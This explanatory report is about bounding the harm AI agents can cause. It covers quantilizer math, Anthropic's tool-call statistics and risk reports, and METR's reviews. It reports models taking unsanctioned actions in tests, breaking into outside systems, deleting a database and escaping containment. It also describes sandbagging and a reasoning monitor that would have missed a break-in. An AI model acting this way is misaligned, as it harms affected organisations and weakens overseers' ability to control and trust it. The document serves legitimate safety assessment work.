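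The retailer could train a model to imitate its best clerks and have it draft 100 replies to a customer. Software would rank the drafts by predicted customer satisfaction and send one of the top ten at random, so q is 0.1. The method only needs samples of the possible replies, so nobody has to list them all.

Let γ(a) be the probability that the baseline produces action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer never chooses an action outside the top fraction. Inside it, each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, because the same choices now share all the probability instead of a fraction q of it. So for every action:

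Q(a) ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the baseline's. The inequality holds for any costs of this kind, so the retailer doesn't need to know which replies are dangerous.

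Suppose one in a million of the clerks' replies would cause a $100,000 lawsuit and the rest would cost nothing. The baseline's expected cost is ten cents a reply. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1 a reply when q is 0.1, and at most $10 when q is 0.01. An agent that always chose the highest-scoring reply might choose the disastrous one every time, if the score favored it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick will probably be good, but searching as hard as possible for the best apple by a faulty standard may turn up only bad ones.

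**The bound applies to expected harm.** In the example, the lawsuit still costs $100,000 when it happens. The agent sends about 175,000 replies a year, so with q at 0.1 the chance of at least one lawsuit in that time could be as high as 83%, compared with 16% for the clerks. A retailer that couldn't survive the lawsuit wouldn't be reassured by an average of $1 a reply. The quantilizer completely rules out a reply only if the baseline would never produce it or it scores too low, and a model that imitates people gives some probability to a great many replies.

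The bound can also weaken over a series of decisions. If the harms from separate replies add up, the total expected harm stays within 1/q times the baseline's. But if harm requires a particular combination of ten replies, each harmless alone, a q of 0.1 can make each reply ten times as likely and the combination up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

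The ceiling is also hard to establish when the baseline's losses and gains are both large. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee disappears if the part of performance that the score leaves out has no upper limit. Suppose that among 1,000 clerk replies, one saves the retailer $90,000 in a way the score doesn't measure, and another loses $90,000. They average zero, so the baseline looks harmless. If the top 100 replies by score include the costly one but not the valuable one, the quantilizer loses an average of $900 a reply.

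Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations, including a pinball game, where agents could get a high score without doing what their designer wanted. The quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than agents that simply maximized the score. However, they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one simulation, and it wasn't pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied.

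For an open-ended system, the hardest part may be finding the baseline. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The retailer has years of clerks' emails, but nobody has a comparable record of safe behavior for a system doing research that people can't do themselves. Quantilizers also give up some of the performance that makes a capable system worth using. They belong to a family of methods that make an agent pursue its target less strongly, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says these methods would reduce performance significantly and are unlikely to be worth it. It describes training that ignores results beyond a short horizon as more promising. Such training gives an agent less reason to learn elaborate, many-step plans and needn't hinder it on short tasks.

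## Partial estimates published so far and how to judge them

Most published figures about AI agents describe how often agents take risky actions or how likely a model is to misbehave. The retailer can use these figures to estimate expected harm, but they rarely give an upper limit on how much harm could occur.

### Anthropic's tool-call study

For its February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude read each call in context and judge how risky it was:

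| What Claude judged | Share | Approximate number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% | 799,000 |
| A person was involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The action was irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to damage per action. Its 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, but the figure would be the same whether all of them sent harmless emails or one of them emptied a bank account. It is also sensitive to Claude's mistakes. If Claude had wrongly judged 1% of the other calls to be reversible, the true number of irreversible calls would be about 17,900, more than twice as many.

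Because Claude judged each call separately, the figure also understates how often a whole job includes an irreversible action. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If the refund agent emails every customer it deals with, it takes about 480 irreversible actions a day.

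The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits a file 1,000 times could appear 1,000 times as often as an agent that makes one bank transfer. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, so the retailer has little reason to expect its own share of irreversible actions to be close to 0.8%.

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Anthropic grouped similar calls and published each group's average score. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. The riskiest group it listed averaged 6.0 and involved hidden code for stealing access keys, though Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls were tests.

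These averages can hide the worst call. If 99 calls in a group score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use that only one customer had thought of wouldn't appear. The company recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements.

Human involvement matters for latency, but the 73% estimate is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. The retailer also can't tell from the percentages alone whether the 8,000 irreversible calls came from agents with safeguards or from the 20% that appeared to have none.

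Anthropic directly measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. By early January 2026, one in 1,000 of these turns lasted more than about 45 minutes, which is enough time for 90 actions at 120 actions an hour. Some runs have lasted much longer. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that summer, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At the same rate, 34 hours would allow 4,080 actions.

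Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic concluded that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That conclusion is reasonable for edits a programmer can undo, but not for irreversible actions such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

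### Company risk reports

AI developers also publish reports on what a misbehaving model could do inside the company that built it. These reports are closer to an estimate of a harm ceiling, although their conclusions are usually about the probability of harm rather than its maximum size.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and said it needed to make faster progress on safeguards. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

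The ratings show that Anthropic's concern has grown, but nobody can compare "low" with a limit such as the retailer's $50,000. The arguments behind the ratings are more useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about has low expected harm. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general, which the report calls "pervasive", is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

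Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. It also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. The $3 overpayments are a similar problem, since no single one is bad enough to attract attention.

The most relevant claim for a harm ceiling is Anthropic's worst-case judgment that, if a model did have unknown pervasive misalignment, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk rating of "low" therefore depends heavily on such models being very unlikely. Suppose there were a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, and a 40% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The total risk from this source would be 0.4%, but someone setting a ceiling would assume the model was misaligned and have to plan for the 40%.

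Anthropic may not be able to do much better yet. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company is open-ended, so the company can't cap its damage as easily as a retailer can cap refunds. A probability estimate is still useful for deciding whether to continue, as long as nobody treats it as a maximum.

Bounding what a model can do is difficult too. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. This judgement is about likely performance, and METR said it would need more time, tests and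 information to be more confident.

Some evaluators have measured how often models misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate under those conditions is about 11% to 35%, but the rate doesn't put an upper limit on the damage one run could do.

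Newer models may misbehave less often. When Anthropic simulated a security exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A drop of that size would reduce expected harm considerably. But at 30%, there is a 97% chance of at least one such action in ten independent runs, so the maximum harm still depends on what the model can access.

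### What outside checking has added

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with different levels of access and different results:

| Date in 2026 | What METR reviewed | What it could see | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| May | Risks from automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
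| October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Method open to question, but risk low |
| November | Risks from automated research, August report | A private version and extensive non-public data | Catastrophic risk low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

In March, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks can't establish much about rare events. For example, five weeks without an incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one incident every 12 days. At the time, nobody had discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's system during a test in January. The break-in doesn't contradict METR's statement, because it happened before the public release and wasn't a catastrophe, but it shows that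 an absence of known incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

A reviewer may also accept a conclusion but not the argument for it. In May, METR objected to the rigor of Anthropic's case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October review also questioned the method while affirming that risk was low. Giving only the final rating would have hidden the disagreement in both cases.

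How much weight a review deserves also depends on who controlled its publication and what evidence the reviewers used. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their work. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but the company redacted nothing and their conclusions stayed the same. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's report. They could check whether the report's argument made sense, but not whether its account of the company's safeguards was correct.

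METR had much better access for its November reviews, but readers could see less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about what the missing evidence showed.

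METR also agreed to investigate the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced in September that METR would be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

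The arrangement helped before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts that led it to the fourth break-in while collecting material to share with METR. If the eight weeks began with the announcement on September 9, they ended on November 4. As of early December, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the break-ins. Its October and November reviews of the risk reports were separate work.

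Investigators need the original records because a model's account of its own behavior can be misleading. Anthropic first relied on its models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the model's break-in because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth.

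### Insurance limits

An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays, not the harm that can occur. If an insurer covers the retailer for up to $1 million of losses caused by its agent, and the agent causes $3 million of losses, the retailer bears the other $2 million. The insurer may also exclude some kinds of harm altogether.

Maximum-loss scenarios are more relevant. Property insurers often estimate the largest fire loss twice, once assuming that protections such as sprinklers work and once assuming that they fail. The names for these estimates vary, but "probable maximum loss" usually means the first and "maximum foreseeable loss" the second. For the refund agent, the largest loss would be $20,000 if the daily cap worked and $420,000 if it failed but the other limits held. A reviewer should ask for both figures.

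An insurer also has to consider that many customers could have losses at once. If 1,000 retailers used the same agent with the same $20,000 cap, one flaw could cost $20 million in a day. Each retailer's ceiling would be correct but would not measure the insurer's total exposure.

### Collections of incidents

Collections of past incidents can show what has already gone wrong, but the number of entries is a poor measure of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI and uses AI to summarize and classify them. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about Anthropic publishing a risk report, so counting every entry as a harmful event would include that publication.

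The classifications can be wrong too. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* describes breaches at companies including Hugging Face and Modal, yet classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that there was "no indication of realized harm". It lists economic and reputational harm as relevant types but gives no amount for either.

Security companies also publish tallies. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. METR's collection of 44 cases covers agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions, so comparing the two totals can't establish which kind of failure is more common. Cyera sells products to prevent such damage, so it has a reason to include borderline cases. The retailer can still use the 188 cases as leads and look for first-hand accounts. For PocketOS, those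 accounts showed that the missing data was recovered, which a tally based on the first reports would have missed.

An incident enters a public collection only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and is willing to talk about it. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents costing $1,000 each and ten costing $1 million each. If the public hears about 1% of the small ones and 90% of the large ones, a collection will contain ten small incidents and nine large ones. Their average cost will be about $474,000, although the true average is about $10,900. If companies hid their largest losses instead, the collection's average would be too low.

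A single well-documented case can still disprove a claim about safety. If a retailer says that its agent can't cause permanent data loss because the hosting company keeps backups, the deletion at PocketOS is a good reason to demand a recovery test. A known loss also sets a minimum for the harm possible with similar access, though the maximum may be much higher.

### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose the retailer claims its refund agent is low-stakes because it can lose at most $20,000, disclose at most 840 records and mislead at most 20 customers before staff stop it. A reviewer could test that claim with five questions.

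**Which harms were left out?** Anthropic's August report includes a separate argument that its list of threats is sufficient, and the retailer should make the same argument for its action inventory. Its claim currently leaves out people who receive a misleading email forwarded by a customer. The reviewer should also check for harms too small to count as a catastrophe, because a report's conclusion that catastrophic risk is low could be correct even if the model might break into one small company.

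**Did the retailer measure the worst case or an average?** A quick test is whether the figure would change if the agent misbehaved twice as often. A worst-case figure would not. The $20,000 cap would stay the same, but AISI's nine in 43 would change, and so would Anthropic's rating of "low" if the difference were large enough.

If the retailer's staff test the permissions themselves, they may repeat the mistakes they made when setting them up. The reviewer should therefore choose and send some forbidden requests without telling them. If the retailer can veto or edit the reviewer's findings, the published review should say so and describe any important evidence the retailer removed.

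**Were the delays measured or assumed?** *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how a gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months. Anyone who assumed the classifiers were working as intended during that time would have been wrong. The retailer's seven-hour delay is better supported because it comes from planted tests and drills, but the claim should include the 72% figure from those tests.

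**What change would make the estimate void?** A new model, tool or credential could, and so could a slower response from staff. The retailer can calculate how much slower that response could become before each ceiling exceeded its threshold:

| Harm | Ceiling with a seven-hour delay | Threshold | Delay that would break the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records disclosed | 840 | 1,000 | Just over 8 hours 20 minutes |
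| Customers misled | 20 | 20 | 24 hours |
| Money lost | $20,000 | $50,000 | 48 hours |

The claim about records is the most fragile. If the next planted test takes eight hours to detect instead of six, and containment still takes an hour, the agent could disclose 1,080 records. The retailer would then have to lower the hourly limit or suspend the agent, even though the ceilings for money and misled customers would still be within their thresholds.
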